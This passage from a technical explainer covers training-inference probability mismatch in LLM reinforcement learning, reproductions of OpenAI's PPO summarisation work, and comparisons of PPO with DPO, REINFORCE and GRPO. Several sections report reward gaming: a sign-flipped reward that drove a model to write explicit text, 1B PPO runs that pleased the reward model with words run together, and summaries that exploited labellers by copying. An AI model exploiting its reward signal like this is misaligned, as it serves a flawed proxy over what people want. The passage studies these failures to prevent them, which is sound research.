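Dropout, as described earlier, moves the ratios away from 1 before any update, and it also adds noise to the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues at Hugging Face turned it off in PPO and, for consistency, in the two stages before it. One can detect the problem by scoring the same batch twice and checking whether the results differ.

Sampling temperature causes a less obvious error. Programs often divide the logits by a temperature below 1 (Huang and colleagues used 0.7), which makes likely tokens more likely. Suppose the undivided logits give two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.7, the policy samples them with probabilities of 0.958 and 0.042. If the training code omits the division, the ratios start at 0.94 and 2.41, and the rare token's ratio is far outside the clip range.

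If the code omits the temperature from both halves of the ratio, the ratios are 1 and look correct, but the gradient is computed for a different distribution from the one that generated the text. In an informal test for the 2023 Hugging Face post, leaving out the division by temperature made the KL divergence rise faster than expected, and performance deteriorated. The post gives no figures. Sampling only from the most probable tokens creates a similar discrepancy, which OpenAI's 2019 code avoided by sampling from the whole vocabulary.

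Padding a prompt can give its tokens the wrong position indices. GPT-2 takes each token's position as an input, and if the program counts padding tokens, the first word of a short prompt may get position 2 instead of 0. In the Hugging Face post's example, the one-word prompt "usually" is padded to three tokens, and with correct indices the model outputs the same logits for the real tokens whichever side the padding is on. Hugging Face's text-generation function already adjusts the positions, though, and the post reports that generation collapsed when indices were also passed to it. An error that is largest for the shortest prompts in a batch suggests that the position indices are wrong.

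Even when padding is implemented correctly, it slightly changes a model's outputs. Huang and colleagues' reward-model scores differed by an average of 0.0005 between left and right padding, although larger differences of opposite sign can cancel out in such an average. The same kind of discrepancy becomes serious when two different programs run the policy.

### Two programs for one model

Most large training runs generate text with a fast inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang and compute gradients with a training engine such as FSDP or Megatron. Yao, Liu and colleagues showed in August 2025 that the two engines can assign very different probabilities to the same token, even though both load the same weights. With Qwen2.5-32B, they found tokens to which vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP a probability of 0. Training that is supposed to use data from the current policy is then unintentionally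 off-policy.

Part of the gap arose because the version of vLLM that Yao and colleagues used didn't return the adjusted probabilities it had sampled from. They patched vLLM to fix this. The rest arises because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Engines use different *kernels*, the small programs that run on a GPU, and these add numbers in different orders.

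Even a single engine can compute different probabilities for the same text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to batch size, which changes with server load and may change how a kernel splits a sum. The researchers sent the same prompt about Richard Feynman to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

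The number format sets the size of the rounding errors. In BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, the next number above 1 is 1.0078. In FP16, an older 16-bit format, it is 1.00098. BF16 trades this precision for a much wider range of magnitudes. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two engines' probabilities for whole responses and found a mismatch about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16. The BF16 mismatch grew quickly with response length because the differences accumulate from token to token.

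In mixture-of-experts models, rounding errors can also send a token through different weights. At each layer, a router scores the model's sub-networks, or experts, and chooses a few for every token. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one the router chooses.

### A control run without any mismatch

Training can collapse for many reasons, so finding a mismatch between the engines' probabilities doesn't prove that it caused the collapse. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match FSDP's to the last bit, and runs the same training with vLLM and, as a control, with VeXact.

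With vLLM and Qwen3-1.7B, the average difference in log-probability was small, but the largest in a batch could reach about 1.0, which corresponds to a ratio of 2.7 or 0.37 before any update. The runs with vLLM deteriorated while those with VeXact did not, and repeats with two other random seeds gave the same result.

The table collects runs from three teams, all in BF16 or with the standard engines.

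| Model | Method | With the mismatch | With a remedy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 8B | Not named | Loss spike near step 318, reward collapses | Smooth with importance weights or identical engines | Thinking Machines |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO | Accuracy peaks at 73% or 84%, depending on the library, then falls | 99% in FP16 | Qi and colleagues (2025) |
| OctoThinker-3B | GRPO | Unstable after about 150 steps | Stable in FP16 | Qi and colleagues (2025) |
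| Qwen3-1.7B | GRPO | Reward falls from 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, near zero after 1,665 | About 0.93 with VeXact | VeXact |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | REINFORCE | Reward falls from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280 | 0.753 with VeXact | VeXact |

The VeXact runs are the strongest evidence that mismatch alone can ruin training, because only the inference engine differs between them. However, the tasks were all mathematical, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a small set of problems.

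### Why the logs can look normal

The GRPO row for Qwen3-1.7B comes from a run that recomputed the old probabilities in the training engine. The VeXact paper reports that the run's KL estimates stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. Those estimates compared the training engine's probabilities only with its own, so they couldn't show that a different engine had generated the text.

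Using the inference engine's own probabilities corrects the denominator of the ratio and makes the disagreement between the engines visible, but doesn't remove it. In that version the reward fell to about 0.4 but not to zero. The gradient still comes from the training engine, and an improvement there may not carry over to the inference engine, which generates the text. During the first ten steps on school mathematics problems, 17.3% of the tokens' log-probabilities moved in the opposite direction to their advantage. With VeXact none did, which is surprising because tokens share weights and an update for one can disturb another.

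PPO's clip offers little protection against numerical mismatch, because it treats a change in the ratio caused by rounding error the same as one caused by a policy update. In their 2026 paper on trust regions, Qi and colleagues show that mismatch makes the ratio especially volatile for improbable tokens, so the clip often acts on noise for those tokens. The VeXact researchers also cite work by Marek and Ryabinin (2026) in which methods that handle outdated data, including PPO's clip, failed against numerical mismatch.

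### Correcting with importance weights

Write $\mu$ for the probability with which the inference engine sampled a token, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the training engine's probability with the same weights. Then

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu} = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu}.$$

The first factor on the right is the usual PPO ratio, which measures how much learning has changed the policy. The second measures the mismatch between sampling and training probabilities. The documentation of verl, a library for this kind of training, describes handling them separately, with PPO clipping the first and the second used as a weight on the loss.

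Yao and colleagues proposed *truncated importance sampling* (TIS), which multiplies each token's loss by $\min(\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu,\, C)$. With $C = 2$, a token sampled with probability 0.10 but given 0.08 by the training engine gets a weight of 0.8. A token sampled with probability 0.01 but given 0.05 by the training engine would get a weight of 5, which $C$ limits to 2. According to their later workshop paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, TIS stabilised training even when the inference engine used heavily compressed weights.

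Weighting single tokens leaves a bias because it ignores the mismatch in earlier tokens. Weighting whole responses removes this bias but adds variance, which Li and Liu (2025) show can grow like $(1+\chi^2)^T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\chi^2$ measures the largest mismatch at one token. With $\chi^2 = 0.001$ and 8,000 tokens, that factor is about 3,000.

A compromise is to discard entire responses whose ratio is too high. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance adopted this masking after four GRPO runs training Qwen3-14B-Base to use tools ended in exploding gradients. Standard fixes had failed, even in the runs that took one step per batch. They report that DeepSeek-V3.2 adopted a version of their method based on the geometric mean of the token ratios, which doesn't automatically grow with response length.

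Qi and colleagues compared these corrections on the 1,460 solvable mathematics problems that they also used in the later trust-region paper.

| Method | Format | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73% or 84% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with token-level TIS | BF16 | 82% or 88% | Collapsed later |
| GRPO with masking of whole responses | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Same experiment in FP16 | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

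The pairs of figures come from two training libraries. On AIME 2024, training with masking reached 34% and training with FP16 reached 39%. Qi and colleagues attribute part of this gap to deployment, because corrections such as masking optimise the model for the training engine's arithmetic, but the inference engine runs it afterwards. Slow learning may also account for some of the gap.

The VeXact researchers got closer to their control by applying TIS to single tokens and also rejecting responses whose accumulated mismatch was too large. Judging responses by $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu$ worked better than judging them by $\pi_\theta/\mu$, which also includes changes from legitimate learning. But they had VeXact to compare with, and without such a control, choosing the thresholds is largely guesswork. Rejection also discards text that took a lot of compute to generate.

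The corrections also require an extra forward pass to compute $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which Qi and colleagues estimate takes about 25% of the training compute. A PPO program that recomputes its old probabilities already runs this pass.

### Removing the mismatch at its source

**Switching to FP16** is the easiest remedy, since it takes a few lines of code and runs at the same speed. Very small gradients round to zero in FP16, so the program multiplies the loss by a large number before computing gradients, then divides the gradients by the same number. Standard training libraries do this automatically. Values in very large models might still exceed FP16's maximum of about 66,000.

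The training and inference engines should both use FP16. Keeping BF16 for training and raising inference to 32 bits also prevented collapse, but made generation nearly three times slower. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about the same in all three formats, so the gain doesn't come from FP16 itself producing better answers. FP16 also helped on a 14-billion-parameter model and on the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. According to the VeXact paper, Hugging Face researchers reported in 2026 that it helped in their TRL library too.

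In FP16, the differences between the algorithms that Qi and colleagues tested almost disappeared. A method that looks better in BF16 may therefore simply tolerate rounding errors better.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that number formats don't fully explain the mismatch. It finds that the mismatch depends on how training has changed the weights and that smaller updates suppress it, so it recommends adjusting the learning rate. This fits Qi and colleagues' own observation that the mismatch grew before every collapse. Rounding may start the problem and training may then amplify it, in which case both remedies should help.

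**Replaying the routing** is an option for mixture-of-experts models. R3 records which experts the inference engine chose for each token and makes the training engine use the same ones. This prevents the largest jumps, but the program has to store and transfer every choice, and the remaining arithmetic still differs between the engines. Replay isn't always necessary. Qi and colleagues' DPPO, described in the previous section, didn't use it and still outperformed GRPO baselines on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

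**Batch-invariant kernels** add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines' Feynman answers were identical. They also slow generation. Producing 1,000 short responses with Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang.

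These kernels make inference repeatable, but the training engine has to match them too. When Thinking Machines aligned both, the KL divergence between the engines was exactly zero throughout training. When they used importance weights instead, it stayed around 0.001 with occasional spikes. Training was smooth in both cases. Large models are harder to match because splitting a calculation across several GPUs also changes the order of addition. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2026) solves this by fixing the order across GPUs. In a post about the same work, Zhang, Ding and colleagues report higher rewards than with batch-invariant kernels alone.

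### From GRPO to PPO

The measured collapses come from experiments with GRPO, REINFORCE and similar methods, mostly on mathematics with checkable answers. None tested PPO with a value model. The same mechanism applies to PPO because it arises from a mismatch between the probabilities computed by the sampling and training engines, and GRPO uses PPO's ratio and clip. The two methods differ only in their advantages, and a value model does not reduce the mismatch.

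Mismatch between the inference and training engines can also distort the KL penalty in PPO for RLHF. If the policy's log-probabilities come from the inference engine and the reference model's come from the training engine, the penalty includes the mismatch, and the policy receives small rewards and punishments for rounding errors. How much this harms full PPO is unknown, but the effect is probably small for 50-token summaries and larger for long reasoning.

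### A test before training

A short check on one batch can catch most of these errors.

1. Generate responses with the planned settings, including the real temperature, prompts of different lengths and some very long responses. Save the probability with which the inference engine sampled each token.
2. Score the batch twice with the training code. Any difference means that dropout is on or that a kernel is nondeterministic.
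3. Score it with the reference model. If the policy starts as a copy of that model, every KL term should be zero.
4. Compare the saved log-probabilities with the training code's. Look at the largest difference and at the total for each response, as well as the average.
5. Make one update, copy the new weights to the inference engine and repeat the comparison. A sudden jump suggests that the copy failed.

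In the fourth step, differences that grow with the amount of padding suggest that the token positions are wrong. If the training code consistently gives rare tokens higher probabilities than the sampling code does, it has probably left out a temperature below 1. Tiny differences in both directions, with a few large outliers, are typical when sampling and training use different engines.

Some libraries log these comparisons without changing the training. Swift's *training inference mismatch* documentation lists the average importance weight, which should be 1, and the effective sample size,

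$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[(w/\mathbb{E}[w])^2\big]},$$

which is 1 when all weights $w$ are equal and lower when they vary. The average is a weak test. In the temperature example above, the weights are 0.94 and 2.41, yet their average over sampled tokens is exactly 1. The effective sample size is 0.92, which does reveal the error. Since the mismatch can grow during training, it is worth logging the effective sample size and the largest difference for the whole run.

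## Reproducing OpenAI's published RLHF results

Two projects at Hugging Face set out to reproduce OpenAI's early work on PPO for language models. A 2023 project matched the learning curves of OpenAI's 2019 code. A 2024 project found, as OpenAI had in 2020, that PPO produced better summaries with larger models. Both projects used models that are now obsolete. Neither asked people to rate the text those models produced, so neither directly tested OpenAI's main evidence, which was how often people preferred its models' text.

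### Matching the 2019 learning curves

Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 human comparisons per task to train the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in one of two styles, cheerful or full of physical description. People preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. The code OpenAI released works only with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, and only with human labels collected before PPO starts. Other researchers could therefore use it to check how the training behaves, but not to repeat the main experiments.

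The Hugging Face team first ran OpenAI's code to get curves for comparison. Part of OpenAI's data was corrupted or lost, so the team substituted similar public data sets. The code's old version of TensorFlow didn't work on A100 processors, so the team needed a machine with eight older 32 GB V100s, which only Amazon's cloud service offered, for about $31 an hour.

The team then rewrote the program in PyTorch and looked for details that made the two versions behave differently. For example, Hugging Face's text-generation function can stop at an EOS token, while OpenAI's 2019 code keeps sampling until it has 24 tokens. The variance used to whiten a batch also differs, because PyTorch by default divides the sum of squared deviations by $n-1$ and TensorFlow divides it by $n$. For nine rewards evenly spaced from 1.2 to 2.0, this gives variances of 0.075 and 0.067, although the difference almost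 disappears in a batch with thousands of tokens. The team also suspected that the original code has a bug, because it shuffles the data with the same random seed in every parallel process.

With these details aligned, the new program's learning curves were nearly identical to the original's on both tasks, which is strong evidence that the two programs train models in the same way. It is weaker evidence for the 2019 results themselves, because the curves track measurements such as the reward model's score, not people's opinions.

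The cause the team demonstrated most clearly was Adam's handling of $\varepsilon$, described earlier. They also suggested that PyTorch's larger early updates might explain the familiar problem of estimated KL divergence becoming negative in RLHF runs, but they didn't test this. They didn't know whether the replacement data affected performance.

The published human results were uncertain. Ziegler and colleagues left error bars off one chart of human evaluations because they had no estimate of how much results varied between training runs, which was the largest source of variation. On Reddit summaries, their model trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 15,000 labels 79% of the time, but beat the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. Even repeating their work exactly could produce noticeably different percentages.

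### A summarisation run that didn't learn to copy

Ziegler and colleagues also used PPO to train GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. They called the models, which mostly copied whole sentences but varied which ones, "smart copiers". The Reddit model began its summary with the post's first three words 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a short account of the same work, gives figures for copying and accuracy.

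| Source of summaries | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate summaries, Reddit | Accurate summaries, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.1% | 3.3% | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 3.7% | 8.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.1% | 16.4% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| PPO | 71.0% | 97.5% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO | 6.0% | 30.4% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

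Labellers preferred the PPO model's Reddit summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time. OpenAI's researchers disagreed and thought the human-written summaries captured the overall message better. They offered two explanations for the model's copying but tested neither. Copying is the easiest way for a model to be accurate, which fits the table, and labellers in a hurry may have chosen whichever summary copied from the text.

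Stiennon and colleagues later switched from sending labellers a continuous stream of work to sending large batches, and gave them regular feedback. The labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. But Stiennon and colleagues also used much larger models, so we can't tell from their better summaries how much of the earlier problem came from the labels.

The Hugging Face team didn't attempt a full reproduction of the summarisation work, which they found slow and unreliable. One run took almost four days, or about $3,000 at Amazon's price, because the processors were busy only about 30% of the time. The reward rose in that run, but the team had trouble reproducing the copying, thought the sample summaries looked overfitted, and didn't find out why.

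This trial was probably too different from the original experiment to count as a failed reproduction. It needed the expensive Amazon machine, which suggests the team was running OpenAI's released code, with its small model and labels collected in advance. In the original experiment, the models that learned to copy were six times as large, and OpenAI kept collecting new labels while they trained. According to OpenAI, summarisation performed poorly without them. The lost data may also have contributed, and one run isn't enough to separate these causes.

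### A sign error in OpenAI's own training

Ziegler and colleagues traced one failure to a mistake made while reorganising their code, which reversed the sign of the reward in an experiment on cheerful text. The objective should have been $r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$. Reversing the sign of the whole expression gives $-r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which rewards the policy for low scores and for moving away from the original language model. That would usually produce incoherent text.

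However, the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The resulting behaviour fits an objective of $-r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which rewards the policy for getting low scores while staying close to natural language. Because the labelling instructions told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent.

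The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. They suggested letting any labeller stop a run, much as Toyota's factory workers can pull a cord to halt the production line. Reading a few samples during the run would have revealed the error, but checking the reward that PPO maximises would not, because it can rise normally when its sign is wrong.

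### Rebuilding the 2020 summarisation work

In the second Hugging Face project, Huang and colleagues tried to reproduce Stiennon and colleagues' results on summarising Reddit posts. They chose this task over general instruction following because short summaries take less compute to train on and their faults are easier to recognise. In the original work, PPO training alone took about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

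OpenAI had released its human comparisons, along with a trained 1.3-billion-parameter model and code for running it. Huang and colleagues trained new reward models and policies on the same comparisons, starting from open Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained every size with four random seeds and one learning rate. Because they reused OpenAI's comparisons, their work tests whether others can repeat the training, but not whether new labellers would express the same preferences.

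The researchers who reproduced OpenAI's results had to infer some of the original procedure, including the fixed reward for responses without an EOS token. They also made what they call an educated guess that the original program reshuffled its prompts each time it reused them.

Huang and colleagues also report a typo in the 2020 paper's formula for the reward model's initial output weights. The paper gives the distribution as $\mathcal{N}(0, 1/(d+1))$, where $d$ is the width of the network, but after checking the code they write it as $\mathcal{N}(0, 1/\sqrt{d+1})$. This may only be a difference in notation, because the second number is usually the variance in papers and the standard deviation in code. Under those conventions, both formulas describe the same distribution.

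### Did larger models do better?

Huang and colleagues found that larger models did better at every stage. Larger supervised models had higher ROUGE scores (a measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one), larger reward models predicted human choices more accurately, and larger PPO models won more often against human-written summaries. GPT-3.5 judged the PPO models' summaries against the human-written ones for accuracy, coverage and coherence, with each pair shown in random order. It preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries nearly 80% of the time.

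The reward models give the closest comparison with the original, because Huang and colleagues tested them on real human choices.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human choices | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | Just under 40% |
| 2.8B | 66.9% | 72.6% |
| 6.9B | 68.9% | 76.7% |

Accuracy at predicting human choices rises by 6.1 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest, a span of 2.8 doublings in size, or about 2.2 points per doubling. Stiennon and colleagues found about 1.8, which is close given that the base models differ. The test data were also demanding, since they contained summaries from 241 different pairs of models or other sources, compared with 47 pairs in the training data.

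The evidence for better summaries is weaker because GPT-3.5 judged them. The 1B reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 less than half the time, so PPO was training the smallest policies towards preferences that GPT-3.5 tended to reject. The two larger reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 more often than with the people whose choices they were trained on. Part of the apparent improvement with size may therefore come from reward models moving closer to GPT-3.5 and sharing more of its preferences. GPT-3.5 may also be easier to predict because it is more consistent than a group of labellers.

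The 1B reward model's 63% agreement with people is compatible with its agreement of less than 40% with GPT-3.5. If the two tests used the same pairs, these figures only require GPT-3.5 and the labellers to disagree on at least about a quarter of them. That much disagreement would not be unusual, since Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other just 66.9% of the time on one set of comparisons. Huang and colleagues don't explain why the smallest reward model differed so much from GPT-3.5.

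OpenAI's human raters had preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time. The new figure of nearly 80% comes from a different judge and from the best run, so it doesn't show that the Pythia model is better. Huang and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 to judge OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. Their 2.8 and 6.9-billion-parameter models outperformed it, but both are considerably larger, and they don't claim that their 1-billion-parameter models did so.

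The difference in base models may matter a good deal. Huang and colleagues compared each token in some of their fine-tuned models' summaries with the pretrained model's most likely token at that point. Most tokens matched, and the differences were mainly at the beginning and end of a summary. They conclude that the ability to summarise comes mostly from pretraining. If so, a reproduction that starts from a different pretrained model can match the trend in the original results more easily than the exact percentages.

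### Two failed runs with the smallest model

Two of the four 1B runs over-optimised their reward model. Their KL divergences reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. PPO had still succeeded as an optimiser, because both runs ended with higher total rewards than the other two 1B runs. With $\beta = 0.05$, the KL penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.25 points from their rewards, so the reward model's scores must have risen by more than that.

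The generated text is clearer evidence of over-optimisation here than a low win rate, which would not be proof on its own because the 1B reward model and the judge often disagreed. Huang and colleagues found that the policies had started to run words together without spaces, in strings that begin like "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The reward model gave this kind of text high scores, although readers would not choose such a summary.

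Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same general pattern with human judges. They trained several policies against an early reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths. As the policies moved further from the supervised model, labellers at first liked the summaries more, then less, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to people's preferences. Because the researchers controlled how hard the policies optimised, the link between optimisation and falling quality is well supported.

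It is unknown why only two of the four 1B runs went wrong. All four used the same settings, but each seed had its own supervised model and reward model, so the fault could have begun in one of these or in PPO itself. Running PPO several times against each of the four reward models could show whether failures recur with particular reward models. The weakness of the 1B reward models is also a plausible cause, since their accuracy on one batch of human comparisons was 50.8%, about the same as guessing.

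These failures also qualify the project's finding that one learning rate is enough for every model size. That rate produced good results with the larger models, but half of the smallest ones failed, which a lower rate or a stronger KL penalty might have prevented.

### Comparing summaries of the same length

PPO lengthened the summaries in both the original work and the reproduction, and longer summaries can cover more of a post. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length explained about a third of the gap between their 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model and the supervised one. After adjusting for length, they found that people still preferred the PPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time.

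Huang and colleagues grouped summaries by their length relative to the human-written one. Their 6.9-billion-parameter PPO model beat the supervised model in every group, so length can't explain all of its advantage. This comparison is the most convincing part of the reproduction, because both models started from the same pretrained model and the same judge evaluated both.

The PPO model also won more often when its summaries were longer. Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may rate longer summaries higher regardless of quality, or that longer summaries may be better, but their data can't distinguish the two explanations.

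Stiennon and colleagues showed that the original reward model was biased towards length. They had labellers make small edits to improve summaries, then looked at the edits that made a summary shorter. People preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Training a policy on such a reward encourages it to write more than people want.

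### trlX and the return to human raters

The developers of trlX, an open-source RLHF library, also tried to reproduce OpenAI's 2020 summarisation results. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF* describes an early attempt with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. During PPO, the reward rose but the ROUGE score fell below the supervised model's. OpenAI had reported the same fall in ROUGE, but this agreement is weak evidence about quality, because Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE matched labellers' choices only about half the time when comparing summaries from models trained with human feedback. The post prints sample summaries and leaves readers to decide whether PPO had improved them.

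The code in the post differs from the original procedure in ways that could affect the result. It uses the EOS token as padding, with the risks described earlier. According to a comment in the code, the reward model learns only from the last position before the padding, but the loss averages over every position after the two summaries diverge. The PPO code subtracts the score of the human-written summary of the same source post from each response's score, whereas Stiennon and colleagues subtracted one average for all source posts. This last change doesn't affect the ranking of responses to a given source post. The post doesn't measure the effect of any of these differences.

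Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) describe a more thorough attempt in *trlX*. They trained models with 440 million to 20 billion parameters, all against the same reward model of about 6 billion parameters. Their KL coefficient was 0.005, a tenth of Huang and colleagues', but they froze all but eight of the policy's layers, which they had observed to reduce drift on other tasks. They then asked people to choose between each PPO model's summaries and those of the supervised model of the same size. At the two largest sizes, people preferred the PPO model's summaries more than 70% of the time.

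| Project | Model | Judge | Compared with | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 6.7B | People | Human-written summaries | About 70%, or 65% adjusted for length |
| Huang and colleagues | 6.9B, best run | GPT-3.5 | Human-written summaries | Nearly 80% |
| Havrilla and colleagues | About 6B and 20B | People | Supervised model of the same size | Above 70% |

Havrilla and colleagues write that their win rates are comparable to those in the original papers. For summaries, however, their chart shows PPO's win rates against supervised models next to OpenAI's win rate against human-written summaries. In the 2020 work, even a large supervised model won only 43% of comparisons with human-written summaries, so a 70% win rate against a supervised model is a smaller achievement than a 70% win rate against human-written summaries.

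The trlX results also can't show whether larger PPO models write better summaries, because the summaries they are compared with change with model size. Huang and colleagues' comparison with a fixed set of human-written summaries suits that question better. But Havrilla and colleagues did use human raters, who preferred PPO to supervised fine-tuning, as OpenAI's had.

The trlX team attributes part of its success to its settings, reporting that batches of at least 128 responses made results more consistent between runs and that dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, without subtracting the mean, significantly improved performance. Zheng and colleagues saw no clear difference when they tested the same kind of reward scaling on a Chinese model. The two teams used different models, data and reward models, and neither team's experiments show which difference explains the disagreement.

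## Comparing PPO with DPO, REINFORCE and GRPO

The reproductions mostly compared PPO with supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether another method would have made better use of the same preferences. In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues found PPO among the weakest methods they tested, while *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found it the best. The models in both papers are obsolete, but the disagreement is still instructive because much of it seems to come from how each team ran PPO.

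### What each rival removes from PPO

DPO starts from a formula that Ziegler and colleagues had used to check PPO. For a given reward and KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor for the prompt. Every policy therefore implies a reward. Putting this reward into the reward model's pairwise loss cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves the DPO loss,

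$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss starts at 0.693 and falls to 0.489 if the preferred response becomes ten times as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable. It falls by the same amount if the preferred response's probability doesn't change and the rejected one becomes a hundredth as probable, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability.

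REINFORCE still generates new responses and scores them, but it treats each response as a single action. Its gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big],$$

where $R$ is the reward after the KL penalty and $b$ is a baseline, such as the running average of all rewards so far. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so there is nothing for a value model to do.

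RLOO generates $k$ responses to each prompt and uses the average reward of the other $k-1$ as the baseline for each one. GRPO also compares responses to the same prompt, but it subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i} R_j, \qquad \hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

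Suppose one of eight responses is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. Ignoring the KL penalty, the correct response has an advantage of 1 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO. If four of the eight are correct, each correct response has an advantage of 0.57 under RLOO and 1 under GRPO. GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives relatively more weight to prompts on which nearly all responses fail or nearly all succeed. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero under both methods, so the prompt provides no learning signal.

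| Method | New responses during training | Reward model or check | Value model | Clip | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Usually |
| RLOO, REINFORCE | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DPO | No | No | No | No | Yes |

### How much of REINFORCE's lead came from REINFORCE

Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 judged each model's responses against those supplied with the data. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won.

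| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| "Vanilla" policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

"Back to Basics" reports that REINFORCE beats PPO by "3.2% to 20.3%" in win rate, meaning percentage points. In the paper's results, vanilla policy gradient leads PPO by 2.8 to 20.3 points and REINFORCE with a running-average baseline leads by 3.1 to 23.3, so the quoted range doesn't quite match either method.

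Ahmadian and colleagues use "vanilla policy gradient" to mean a method that, like PPO, treats each token as an action and trains a value model. It amounts to PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and without the clip and the probability ratio. This method achieves 83% to 90% of REINFORCE's lead over PPO. REINFORCE also removes the value model and treats the whole response as one action, which adds only 0.3 to 3.0 points.

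The results therefore support simpler methods mainly for their efficiency, since REINFORCE does about as well as a good version of PPO and uses one fewer network. They are weaker evidence that value models do harm. Clipping made little difference in the same team's tests, so most of the gap probably comes from $\lambda$, but the training details don't include the PPO baseline's $\lambda$.

RLOO's larger lead, of 10 to 32 points with four responses per prompt, isn't like-for-like either, because RLOO probably needed several times as much generated text as PPO for the same number of training steps. More responses didn't always help, since two per prompt did better than four on dialogue with Pythia.

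### Three additions to PPO

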